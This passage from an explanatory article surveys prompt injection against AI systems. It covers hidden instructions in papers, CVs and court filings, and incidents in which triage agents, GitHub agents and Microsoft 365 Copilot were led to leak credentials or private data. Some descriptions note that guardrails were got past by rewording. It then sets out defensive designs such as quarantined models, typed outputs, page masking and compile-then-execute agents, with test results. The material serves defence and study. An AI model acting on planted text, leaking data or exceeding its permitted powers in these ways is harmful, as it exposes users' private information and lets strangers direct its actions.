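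AI-written reviews are common enough for a changed verdict to matter. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that 21% of reviews at one 2025 AI conference were likely AI-generated. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of another conference, ICLR 2024, which estimated that AI had helped with at least 15.8% of reviews. Papers that received such a review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points higher if they were borderline. The analysis inferred AI use from the text and cannot prove that the reviews caused the difference. Still, it seems quite possible that hidden instructions have already got some papers accepted.

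An AI review can be a poor guide to a paper's quality even without an attack. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers edited 133 accepted papers, sometimes breaking a step in the argument that the conclusion depended on and sometimes making only superficial changes. The automated reviewers did not score the papers with broken arguments significantly lower. An editor who relies on such scores may already have little protection against bad science, and an attack reduces it further.

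Hidden checks can also do damage. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, planted similar instructions in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he noticed the text and thought the paper's authors had added it. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it.

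### Job applications and advertisements

In hiring, there is more evidence of attempts than of results. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, on 40 pages, and 502 demanding a positive review of something. Most CVs never appear on a public page, so the number of applicants who try this could be far larger. We also can't tell from these counts whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

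The harm would be hard to detect even if it were common. An employer who interviews an unqualified candidate will often find out, but nobody checks on the qualified candidate whom the program ranked eleventh. That person gets an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect manipulation. Employers use hidden text as well. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in application systems meant to expose applicants who had an AI agent apply for them.

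Advertising platforms that use a model to check adverts give scammers a similar incentive. A scammer cares only about the verdict on their own advert, so checking adverts separately would not help. The same-result test fails completely here because the honest way to get approval is to advertise something the rules allow, which is no use to someone selling a fake investment. The victims never see the verdict, only an advert that the platform has apparently approved.

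Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions to promote a product or other content, aimed mainly at AI search tools, on about 1,000 pages. If one of these works, a shopper who asks an AI system for advice receives an advert that looks like a neutral recommendation. The study has no separate category for text aimed at advert checkers, so its figures can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

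### People who rely on a false summary

People who read a summary instead of the original may not notice when the summary is wrong. In August 2026, a Techdirt post described a litigant without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI systems in court filings, was caught, and hid more. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned about this a year earlier. A tool that summarises a brief reads all the text in the file, including white text on a white background, so one side could influence the court's summary without the judge seeing how. The other side could not respond because it would not know about the hidden argument. Lawyers who tried this on several models found that some flagged the hidden text and others did not.

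The ICML case suggests that some people barely check. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used a model in more than half of their reviews. These reviewers had already broken a rule to save effort, so they were probably less careful than most readers. But they were also experts with the original paper at hand, while a shopper knows less and has less reason to check.

A model's answers are easier to check if it quotes the source for each statement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this for reviews, CVs and leaflets about medicines. It works best for specific facts. If the program reports that a candidate has ten years of experience and shows the line it relied on, the recruiter can check it in seconds. Ordinary code can also rule out invented quotations by confirming that the quoted words appear in the document.

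A quotation is less helpful for checking a judgement about many documents. If a summary lists "breaks easily" as a drawback and quotes one review, the reader cannot tell whether two customers complained or fifty. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the user might have to count the quotations, which takes away much of the benefit of a summary. The quotations also show why a product was recommended but not why another was left out, so an attack that discredits a competitor could go unnoticed. And once attackers see which kinds of sentences the program tends to quote, they can write reviews that contain them.

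Hidden text is a further problem because a quotation from it would match the file exactly. Lin recommends comparing the file's text with the text a program recognises in an image of the page. Anything that appears only in the file is invisible to a human reader, and the program can remove it before the text reaches the model. This would have stopped the white text in CVs and papers, but not Gal's reworded abstracts, which are visible on the page.

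Showing only quotations protects least against omissions. In the leaflet case, the program shows patients only passages copied from a trusted official leaflet, but the attack comes through the question, which a patient might have copied from somewhere else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that such a question could cause the model to leave out the contraindications, the conditions under which a patient should not take the medicine. A patient could check every quotation, find no mistake and still take something dangerous. The operator could prevent this particular omission by having ordinary code display the contraindications, whichever passages the model selects.

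## How can a reading step lead to actions nobody wrote into the program?

A developer may ask a model only to sort or summarise text, but build the program so that the model's output can cause other actions. This happens if the model has its own tools, if its answer goes to another model that has tools, if software runs the answer as code, or if an interface displays the answer with links or images that send data out.

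### When the reading model has tools

Suppose the shop replaces its classifier and most of its code with one model that reads each message and can search orders, pay refunds and send email. The prompt still asks the model only to sort messages and pay small refunds. Willison points out that an attacker can use plain language to lead the model to write a tool request itself. The message then doesn't need to contain a request in the program's set format, which ordinary code could easily filter out. The model's request looks the same as one the developer wanted, so the code carries it out. A stranger's message could therefore make the shop email its customer list to an outside address, although nobody planned such an email.

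The potential harm depends on which tools the agent can use. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of an assistant that can send messages for its user. An attacker could make it send phishing links to the user's colleagues, and the messages would pass the usual checks for forged email because they came from the user's account. An assistant that can run commands could run the attacker's commands, possibly with all of the user's permissions.

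This is the confused deputy problem again. The shop's customers cannot log in to its payment system, but its program can. When the program requests a payment, the payment system confirms that the program is allowed to pay, but nobody checks who the program is acting for.

In ordinary software, a developer can often repair this by attaching the requester's identity to every request and checking that person's permissions. David C argues that no such repair works for language models. Once a model has read the developer's words and a stranger's together, it cannot reliably tell whose words led to a request. David C therefore recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

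For the shop, this means a model reading a logged-in customer's message could look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. It could not pay a refund by itself, because customers cannot do that either. If the customer has pasted in a courier's notice, the courier is also an author of the message, so the model should have only the permissions that both of them have.

### When another model reads the answer

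The shop would still be at risk if it took all tools away from the reading model. Suppose the classifier also writes a short summary of each complaint, and a second model, which can search orders and send email, uses the summaries to help staff. The second model never sees a customer's message, but Willison warns that malicious text can make a model's output carry the same injection, or a modified version of it. The injection then passes from model to model until it reaches one with tools.

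This mistake is easy to make because the summary looks like the shop's own text. The shop's model wrote it in the shop's style, but a stranger influenced the content. The developer needed to separate text that outsiders can influence from text that the second model may treat as instructions, and rewriting the message did not do that.

In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) tested a similar case. He built a small page for customer orders and an agent that summarised failed software tests for the page's developers. One customer's delivery note was too long for the page, so a test failed, and the error message quoted the full note, including text addressed to the agent. In November 2026 he ran the agent with three open models. One acted on the planted text in 156 of 165 attempts, and the other two in 12 and 9.

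The two more resistant models still copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A model can therefore ignore an instruction and still pass it on to another model that follows it. This was one person's test system, not a real product, and other models might copy less. But it shows that text a stranger enters in an order form can pass through a test and an error message into an agent's prompt, even though few people would think of a test result as something a customer can write.

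Willison makes an exception for answers that code can check, such as one category from a fixed list, because they can't contain an instruction to the next model.

### When a computer runs the answer

The shop might also want to look up the order a customer mentions. The extractor could return an order number, and the code could put it into a database query that the developer wrote in advance. Or the model could write the whole query and the code could run it. This is more flexible, since it can handle a customer who remembers only the colour of a vase and the month of the order. But the customer's text can then influence the query itself, which may be able to read or delete any record the program can reach.

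The reading model in this version has no tools in the usual sense, but the program runs whatever the model writes, which in effect gives it one. The developer has removed the boundary between data and code. This boundary is easy to restore, unlike the one inside the model, because parameterised queries work as well for an order number from a model as for one from a web form.

The same problem is usually worse with shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. A refund tool can only pay refunds, but a tool that runs shell commands can read files, install software or contact other computers, depending on what the machine allows. A developer who adds such a tool so that an agent can look things up also lets the agent do many other things that nobody chose individually.

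### When the answer contains links or images

A program can leak data even if it only displays text. A browser automatically requests each image on a web page from the address given in the page, and that address can contain other information. If a model writes an image address that points to an attacker's server and includes private data, the reader's browser sends the data as soon as the answer appears. A link can leak data in a similar way, but only if the reader clicks it.

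Suppose the shop's staff read summaries of complaints on a web page, and the model that writes them can also see other customers' orders. A hostile message could lead the model to put some of that order information into an image address in its summary. When an employee opened the summary, the browser would try to load the image and send the information to the attacker, even though the model had only written text. To prevent this, the shop would need to stop the page from contacting outside servers when it displays a summary.

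Such leaks require three things, which Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one stops the leak. For instance, if the model has access only to the message it is summarising, an image address can reveal nothing that the sender did not write.

Developers can also let the page show links and images only from approved addresses. Microsoft distinguishes defences that make an attack less likely from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail, and blocking known ways of sending data out can belong to the second group. But the guarantee covers only the ways the developer has thought of. Willison notes that an attacker could also use the displayed answer to persuade users to copy their data and paste it into the attacker's website, which would work without any link.

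Even a choice between two permitted actions can leak information. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can see whether an agent called a tool can learn one bit each time, the answer to a yes/no question. In the shop this is harmless as long as the classifier reads only the customer's message, so the shop has good reason to keep other customers' records out of the classifier's prompt.

### Agents that sorted bug reports

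Some of the best-documented cases come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code in collections called repositories. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, which is a bug report or a request, on a public repository. Popular projects receive many issues, and some use an AI agent to triage them, which means sorting them and deciding which need attention, much like the shop's classifier does.

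Cline, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, added such an agent on 21 December 2025. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Its official permissions let it read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that published new versions of Cline's software every night. Someone who took over the triage agent could use those files to reach the publishing job and its credentials.

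The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did not deal with the report until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong one, leaving an exposed one active.

On 17 February, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody took any user data. Still, thousands of people may have received an agent they hadn't asked for, with full access to their computers.

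Cline confirms that an outsider used the credential but does not explain how the outsider got it, so the triage agent's role is slightly less certain than the headlines suggest. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) attributes the theft to the triage flaw and dates it to 27 January. It also finds the evidence more consistent with a security researcher's demonstration than with a malicious campaign. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives the triage flaw as the cause too, but adds the word "reportedly". If the theft did happen on 27 January, it came 26 days after Khan's report, and Cline could have prevented it by removing the agent in early January.

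Google had a similar agent that used its Gemini model to read and categorize new issues. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security took control of it. The agent could run shell commands, and the program approved all its tool calls automatically. To limit the risk, Google's developers had kept the main GitHub credential out of the agent's settings, but a copy remained in a file that the agent could read.

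The researchers tested the flaw on one of Google's live repositories, where the agent published an access key and other credentials in a public issue. They immediately blanked the issue and told Google on 16 April 2026. They also showed that an attacker could then change the code of gemini-cli, Google's widely used coding agent, but only in their own copy of the system and with a less strict prompt for the model. This second test shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but doesn't measure how often an injection would succeed. Lisichkin reports no malicious use.

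Google disabled the agent on several repositories on 17 April and published a fix on 24 April. Before the fix, developers could give the agent a list of permitted commands, but the program ignored the list whenever automatic approval was on. An agent permitted to run only two harmless commands could therefore run any command.

The flaw spread because developers copied it. Pillar found the same setup in at least eight other Google repositories and traced its wider use to Google's published examples. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the same general pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies.

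### A private file in a public comment

GitHub's own product for building such agents has much stricter limits. *Under the hood* (March 2026) starts from the assumption that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The agent runs in a separate environment without credentials and can only read from GitHub. To post a comment or propose a change, it submits a request. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the developer allowed that kind of action, whether there are too many requests, and whether the text contains secrets or other unwanted content.

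An agent can still leak data under these rules. Levi's *GitLost* describes a demonstration by the security firm Noma in July 2026. The agent could read all of an organisation's repositories, including private ones, and could comment on issues. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, and the agent replied in a public comment with the contents of a file from a private repository.

The agent was allowed to read and to comment, so it did not need a shell or a stolen credential for this. The program had no rule about what private data could go into a public comment. A filter for secrets may well let an ordinary private document through, because it doesn't look like a password. GitHub had written in March that in the following months it would add controls based on whether data was public or private.

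GitHub also had guardrails meant to make the model refuse such requests, but the researchers got past them by changing the wording. According to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, Noma said no change to the code could fix the flaw and suggested a warning in the documentation, which GitHub had not added. Noma's view seems too pessimistic, because code can stop an agent that answers public issues from reading private repositories, even if it may not be able to make the model resist every injection.

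### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using the emails, chats and files that its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make it leak this information by sending the user an email. Aim Labs disclosed the flaw as EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) give a detailed history of it in *EchoLeak*. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with internal documents. Its answer could then contain an image address with private data in it, and the user's software would request that address automatically, leaking the data.

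A developer who looked only at Copilot's tools might have missed the risk, because Copilot could not send emails by itself. The researchers also got past all the protections Microsoft had added: a detector for injections, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of sites from which Copilot's answers could load images.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of this kind to work without a click, while Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

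Researchers have since found other ways to get data out of Copilot. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which could expose emails, calendar entries and files if a user clicked once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reports that this was also a demonstration and that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers.

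In December 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs described three more leaks, together called ReLeak, that again needed only an email and an ordinary question from the user. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Microsoft had fixed all three leaks by 15 November. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a campaign to steal data from victims, but the researchers know of no real attacks.

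Microsoft fixed each of these flaws, and none is known to have harmed a customer. But the pattern suggests that blocking leaks one at a time is a weak defence for a product with so many features. As long as Copilot reads strangers' emails together with private files, any new way to display or save an answer may create another leak.

### Which powers a reading step needs

The principle of least privilege is that each part of a system should have only the powers its task requires. Microsoft advises developers to give agents as few privileges as possible, grant them only when needed, and remove them after each use.

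A classifier only has to receive a text and a list of categories and return one of the categories. It doesn't need tools, credentials, internet access or records about other people. Ordinary code with its own limited permissions can carry out any action that should follow. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes this arrangement for agents, where the agent requests an action and a separate job checks the request and carries it out.

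The table shows which power each reading step could have done without, and what removing it would probably have prevented.

| Case | Power to remove | What this would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Cline's triage agent | Running shell commands | Reaching the publishing job and its credentials through the agent |
| Google's triage agent | Running shell commands | Reading and publishing credentials |
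| GitLost | Reading private repositories | Posting a private file in public |
| EchoLeak | Displaying images from outside addresses | Leaking data without a click |

The choice is easy for the two triage agents, because sorting bug reports does not require a shell. Cline removed its agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. It compares its old setup to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

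These two cases also show that an agent can have more access than its official permissions list. Cline's agent was not allowed to change code, and Google's was not supposed to have the main credential, but both could reach much more through the machines they ran on. A developer therefore has to check which files, stored credentials and other jobs a reading step can reach, as well as its official permissions.

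Copilot is harder to restrict because people use it to combine their emails with their files. It could stop loading images from outside addresses without losing much, though data could still leak through a clickable link. Keeping strangers' emails out of answers about internal documents would protect more. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside communications. They say this makes Copilot less useful, since a relevant fact may be in a customer's email.

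Mikhalev's experiment shows how well least privilege can work even when a model is easily manipulated. His agent had no credentials for the test service, the company chat or the servers. It read the test results through one restricted channel and posted its summary through another. One model tried to act on the planted text about 95% of the time, but the restrictions stopped every attempt.

Mikhalev also lists five kinds of harm an agent could do by following such a note, only two of which need network access. An agent needs no extra powers to leave a failed test out of a summary, and a team that relies on the summary might release broken software. Similarly, a triage agent without a shell could still put a report of a serious security flaw in the wrong category.

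## Which designs keep outside text from adding actions?

A model without tools can read a stranger's message fairly safely, but many useful tasks involve both reading and acting, such as summarising the day's emails and sending the summary to a colleague. Several designs make this safer by having one part of the program read the text and another, the planner, choose the actions. Their aim is control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan the user authorised. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define it as a guarantee that the planner alone determines which function calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee does not cover the values passed to those calls.

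### Two models and a controller

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and chooses which tools to call. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary code that runs the tools, calls both models and carries data between them.

The planner never receives the untrusted text. When it requests an email, the controller stores the email in a variable and returns only the variable's name to the planner. The planner can then call the quarantined model to summarise that variable, and the controller stores the summary in a second variable. To show the user the summary, the planner writes a reply containing the second variable's name, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

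Willison makes an exception for categories from a fixed list, because a planner that learned nothing about the text could not decide much. The controller passes on an answer only if it exactly matches a category, so "refund" followed by another sentence would fail the check.

Suppose the shop used this pattern in version A, where refunds go to the account on file. A customer asks for a €30 refund for a broken vase and, in the same message, tells the shop's AI to email the customer list to an outside address.

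| Planner's request | What the quarantined model reads | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the new message | Nothing | The name VAR1 |
| Sort VAR1 into one of four categories | The whole message | "Refund" |
| Extract the amount from VAR1 | The whole message | 30 |
| Pay €30 to the account on file | Nothing | Confirmation of the payment |

The instruction about the customer list reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. The controller rejects any answer from that model other than a category or a whole number. The planner may be able to send email, but it never receives the instruction. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer in the right form, so the €50 limit should stay in ordinary code.

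In version B, the quarantined model would also copy the account number into a variable, and the planner would put that variable's name in the payment request. This keeps any injection away from the planner, but it also prevents the planner from detecting that the account belongs to a stranger.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" in the same post. It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. For example, a developer might later add the customer's last message to the planner's prompt to make its replies friendlier, without realising that this removes the separation.

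### Choosing the actions in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three designs that fix the possible actions before the program handles outside data. The designs differ mainly in how complicated a task they allow.

In action selection, a model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never sees the results. An action can be a template, such as a database query with a blank for an order number. The shop's original program works much like this, so a stranger can still influence which action is chosen and what fills the blanks. The design does not suit tasks in which the model must see one result before choosing the next step.

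In plan-then-execute, the planner reads the user's request and produces a fixed list of tool calls. The results of early calls can supply the contents of later ones, but they cannot change which calls the program makes. In the earlier example of an assistant that sends the day's schedule to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry could therefore change the email's text but not its recipient. The design also doesn't protect a user who pastes malicious text into the request, because the planner reads that text before making the plan.

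In code-then-execute, the planner writes a program that can call tools and quarantined models. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle a request such as "save every attachment that is an invoice", where the number of attachments isn't known in advance. For the schedule, the program would read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and email the result to the boss. The malicious entry could still change the email's text.

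This flexibility can greatly improve an agent's success rate. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Baya, an agent that uses websites. An early version wrote a structured list of calls for a simple engine to carry out, and the current version writes a Python program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the average success rate across four websites rose from 66.9% to 82.4%. The biggest gains were on shopping sites, where tasks often require filtering or ranking many pages of results.

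The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison added a note to the 2023 post saying that CaMeL addresses a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Foerster and colleagues say that CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any outside data arrives, and an interpreter then runs it while enforcing rules about data access. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and chat applications, CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines, about five tool calls and about four branches.

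According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL's interpreter checks each tool call against the origin of its data. The dual-model pattern has no such check, so nothing would stop a planner from passing an attacker's address to an email tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, which keeps features that make it hard to work out in advance where data might go. A language designed for security, with simple conditions and a limit on every loop, would make stronger guarantees possible.

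### Why a number cannot carry a sentence

Willison's exception for fixed categories also applies to other narrow answers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model send the planner only four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no answers, and choices from a list that the developer has written and checked. None of these can hold the free text an attacker would need to pass the planner an instruction. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, an attacker who fully controls it can only choose which answer the planner receives.

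The amount of information matters as well as the type. A yes/no answer carries one bit, and a choice among the shop's four categories carries two. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence if each number stood for a letter, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. One enormous number could in principle do the same, although the planner would have to decode it before following the instruction. A developer can rule this out by setting a range, since the shop has no reason to accept a refund request for a 200-digit number.

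Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on three agents whose planners need to know something about the untrusted text.

The first is a shopping agent that reads product reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots, so the planner can compare them with the user's calendar without reading the messages.

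The third agent has the hardest task, repairing software from bug reports that anyone could have written. A quarantined model reads the report and passes on only the type of bug, the expected size of the repair, and the files and line numbers that seem relevant. A planner that has never seen the report looks at a clean copy of the code and drafts three repair plans. Another quarantined model compares the plans with the report and returns the number of the best one.

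The attackers tried to stop a purchase, extract private calendar entries, and make the bug-fixing agent create an unrelated file, and in all three cases the attack success rate fell to zero. The bug-fixing design is the most interesting because it shows that a planner can sometimes act on a report without reading any of its words. But the planner doesn't receive anything that does not fit the form, which might include an explanation of why an obvious repair would break something else.

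### Hiding parts of a web page

Separating trusted from untrusted text is harder on the web, because an agent usually has to look at a page to know what it can do there, and that page may contain both a shop's buttons and strangers' reviews. Nikolić and colleagues published Untrusted Content Masking, a design for this problem, in July 2026.

The design relies on the structure of web pages, which consist of nested elements such as menus, buttons and comments. Someone marks the elements that contain untrusted content, and the software replaces each one with a placeholder before the agent sees the page. The placeholder can have a description such as "user comment". The agent still sees the layout and the trusted text. It can click on a hidden element if the task requires it, but clicking does not reveal the content.

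If the agent needs information about a hidden element, it sends a question to a quarantined model. It has to specify the element and the type of answer: yes/no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list. For numbers, it also has to set a minimum and a maximum. The quarantined model reads the element and writes out its reasoning, but the agent receives only the answer, and only if the answer has the right type.

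In Jacob and colleagues' design, the developer decides beforehand what the quarantined model will report. Here, the agent can make up new questions as it works, which suits unfamiliar tasks better but could also make it easier to extract text piece by piece, for example one letter at a time. The software therefore allows at most five questions about each element and ten options per list. Five choices among ten options carry about 17 bits, or roughly two characters of ordinary text.

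Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a forum and a job board, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks required information from untrusted elements, such as the amount of a past payment to a named person. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it on both halves. The typical cost per task with masking was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without it, with the larger increases on tasks that needed questions. Masking made about 15% of tasks cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through.

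The team also tested the design on GitLab, a real application for storing and discussing code, because sites built for an experiment may be easier to divide into trusted and untrusted parts than real ones. They used 41 types of task from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. Masked agents completed most of them but gave up on four types that required free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. For these, the team let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first, and the agents then did as well as undefended ones. This fallback depends on users checking the text carefully, and Willison warned in 2023 that people who have to approve everything will soon click "OK" without reading.

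These tests measured usefulness and cost, and the pages contained no attacks. To measure security, the team used WASP, a set of attacks on web agents with goals such as deleting a project or adding the attacker to it. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team strengthened them and changed the user's task to make the agent read the text containing the attack. The strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4 agent, 8% of the time with a warning in the prompt, and never with masking.

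The reason for the zero result matters more than the result itself, because any test uses a limited set of attacks. Here the attacker's words cannot reach the agent, however persuasive they are. This argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the site's owner does not put malicious text in the trusted parts of the page. Nikolić and colleagues suggest keeping a list of trusted sites and using weaker defences elsewhere.

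The other assumption is that every untrusted element is marked correctly. When the team left only the description containing the attacks unmarked, the attack success rate rose to 6%. This is close to the rate for a simple warning, and the measurements are too uncertain to tell the two apart. Failing to mark one element can therefore reduce a guarantee to a defence that usually works.

Marking GitLab, Reddit or Booking.com by hand took only 15 to 30 rules per site. In another test, a model wrote the rules from a copy of the page with all the text removed, so that no injection could influence the model. Of the groups of elements marked untrusted by hand, the model missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. This approach could help an owner draft the rules, but a person would need to check them before relying on the guarantee.

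### Tasks that depend on the data

All these designs hide information from the planner, which makes some tasks harder. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains which tasks this affects most.

Let *d* be the data an agent might find, such as the contents of a mailbox, and let *A(d)* be the set of all sequences of tool calls and final answers that would complete the task with that data. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

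⋂ *A(d)* ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*

Otherwise, the task is data-dependent. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a call that passes on a variable counts as the same call regardless of what the variable contains.

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent because the agent takes the same steps whatever the emails contain, so the planner never has to read them. Summarising the emails first is also data-independent, although a quarantined model has to write the summary.

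Suppose an agent must check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. This task is data-dependent. Whether the agent should create an event or stop depends on what the emails contain, so no single sequence of actions is always right. A planner that sees only variable names cannot do this task, but it can if the quarantined model may give it one yes/no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar.

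Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this way. The table gives the percentage of each type.

| Application | Same steps, no model needs to read the text | Same steps, a model reads the text | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack (chat) | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

In tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, agents completed fewer tasks when the planner could not see untrusted values. An ordinary agent completed between 70% and 99% of tasks, depending on the application. An agent that kept the values in variables and had no quarantined model completed between 38% and 57%. Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent and never against the agent that used variables.

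Their own system, Fides, adds a quarantined model and lets the planner look inside a variable when needed. It completed 50% to 65% of tasks. Without further rules, it let 21 attacks through because the planner could still read untrusted text. Fides is meant to run with trust labels, which record where data came from, and policies that block risky calls. With these switched on, no attack succeeded.

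Part of the loss came from the model's mistakes rather than the design. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, completed 68% of the travel tasks with Fides and its policies, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Current models are much stronger, so the loss on data-independent tasks is probably smaller now. But a better model cannot help when the planner needs information that the design blocks.

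The shop's task is data-dependent, since the right action depends on the message. It is still easy to secure, because the developer can write all four branches in advance and have the code select one based on the message's category. Data-dependent tasks are therefore a serious problem only when nobody can list the possible actions beforehand.

### Writing the program before opening the page

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tasks are rare on the web. Most web agents repeatedly look at a page and choose an action, so they read strangers' text just before every decision. Piet and colleagues want agents to write a complete program first, using only the user's request and a description of what the website can do. Text from the page can then fill in values or select a branch, but the agent does not write new steps in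 response to it.

To estimate how many tasks would allow this, they examined all 860 tasks in their version of WebArena, which includes a shop, a forum, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They judged that ordinary code could do 81% of the tasks without any model reading the page. The other 19% needed a quarantined model for work such as judging whether a review is negative, but their steps could still be fixed in advance. That share ranged from 9% on GitLab to 91% on Wikipedia. They found no task in which the agent would have to take its steps from the page.

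This estimate is a judgement about what is possible, made without running an agent. One person labelled each site's tasks and the group of six then agreed on the labels, so there is no measure of how often independent judges would disagree. The estimate also assumes that every website offers a complete, well-documented set of functions for programs to use. WebArena's forum offers only 16 functions, enough for 33% of its tasks.

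Chow and colleagues supplied the missing functions for Baya, an agent they built in November 2026. They wrote a full set by hand for four of WebArena's sites. Where a site had no suitable function, they wrote one that operates the browser in a fixed way. Baya's planner can search the descriptions of these functions and test its program on invented data, but it can't access the live site. The table compares Baya with two agents that choose one step at a time. The success rates are averages over three models and 581 tasks.

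| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Step by step, browser and site functions | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |

Surprisingly, the more restricted agent completed more tasks. The site functions explain some of its lead, but the second agent had the same functions and still did worse. Chow and colleagues suggest that models are good at writing programs and that having fewer choices at each step helps. However, the lead over the better of the other agents was 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, which did better working step by step on both shopping sites. Some tasks are easier in a browser. Reordering an item takes one click on a "Reorder" button, while a program has to find the old order, fill a new cart, and supply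 the addresses.

None of the 84 WASP attacks influenced Baya's actions with any of the three models in the security test. The attacks influenced the step-by-step agents in 25.5% of cases with the browser only and 16.2% with the site functions. These rates include attacks that influenced a step along the way without reaching their final goal. Attacks reached that goal in only one of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, and there only 5.6% of the time. On GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks influenced neither step-by-step agent, so Baya's zero there is not evidence for its design. The contrast with Baya was clearest on the forum, where attacks influenced the step-by-step agents in up to 52.8% of cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

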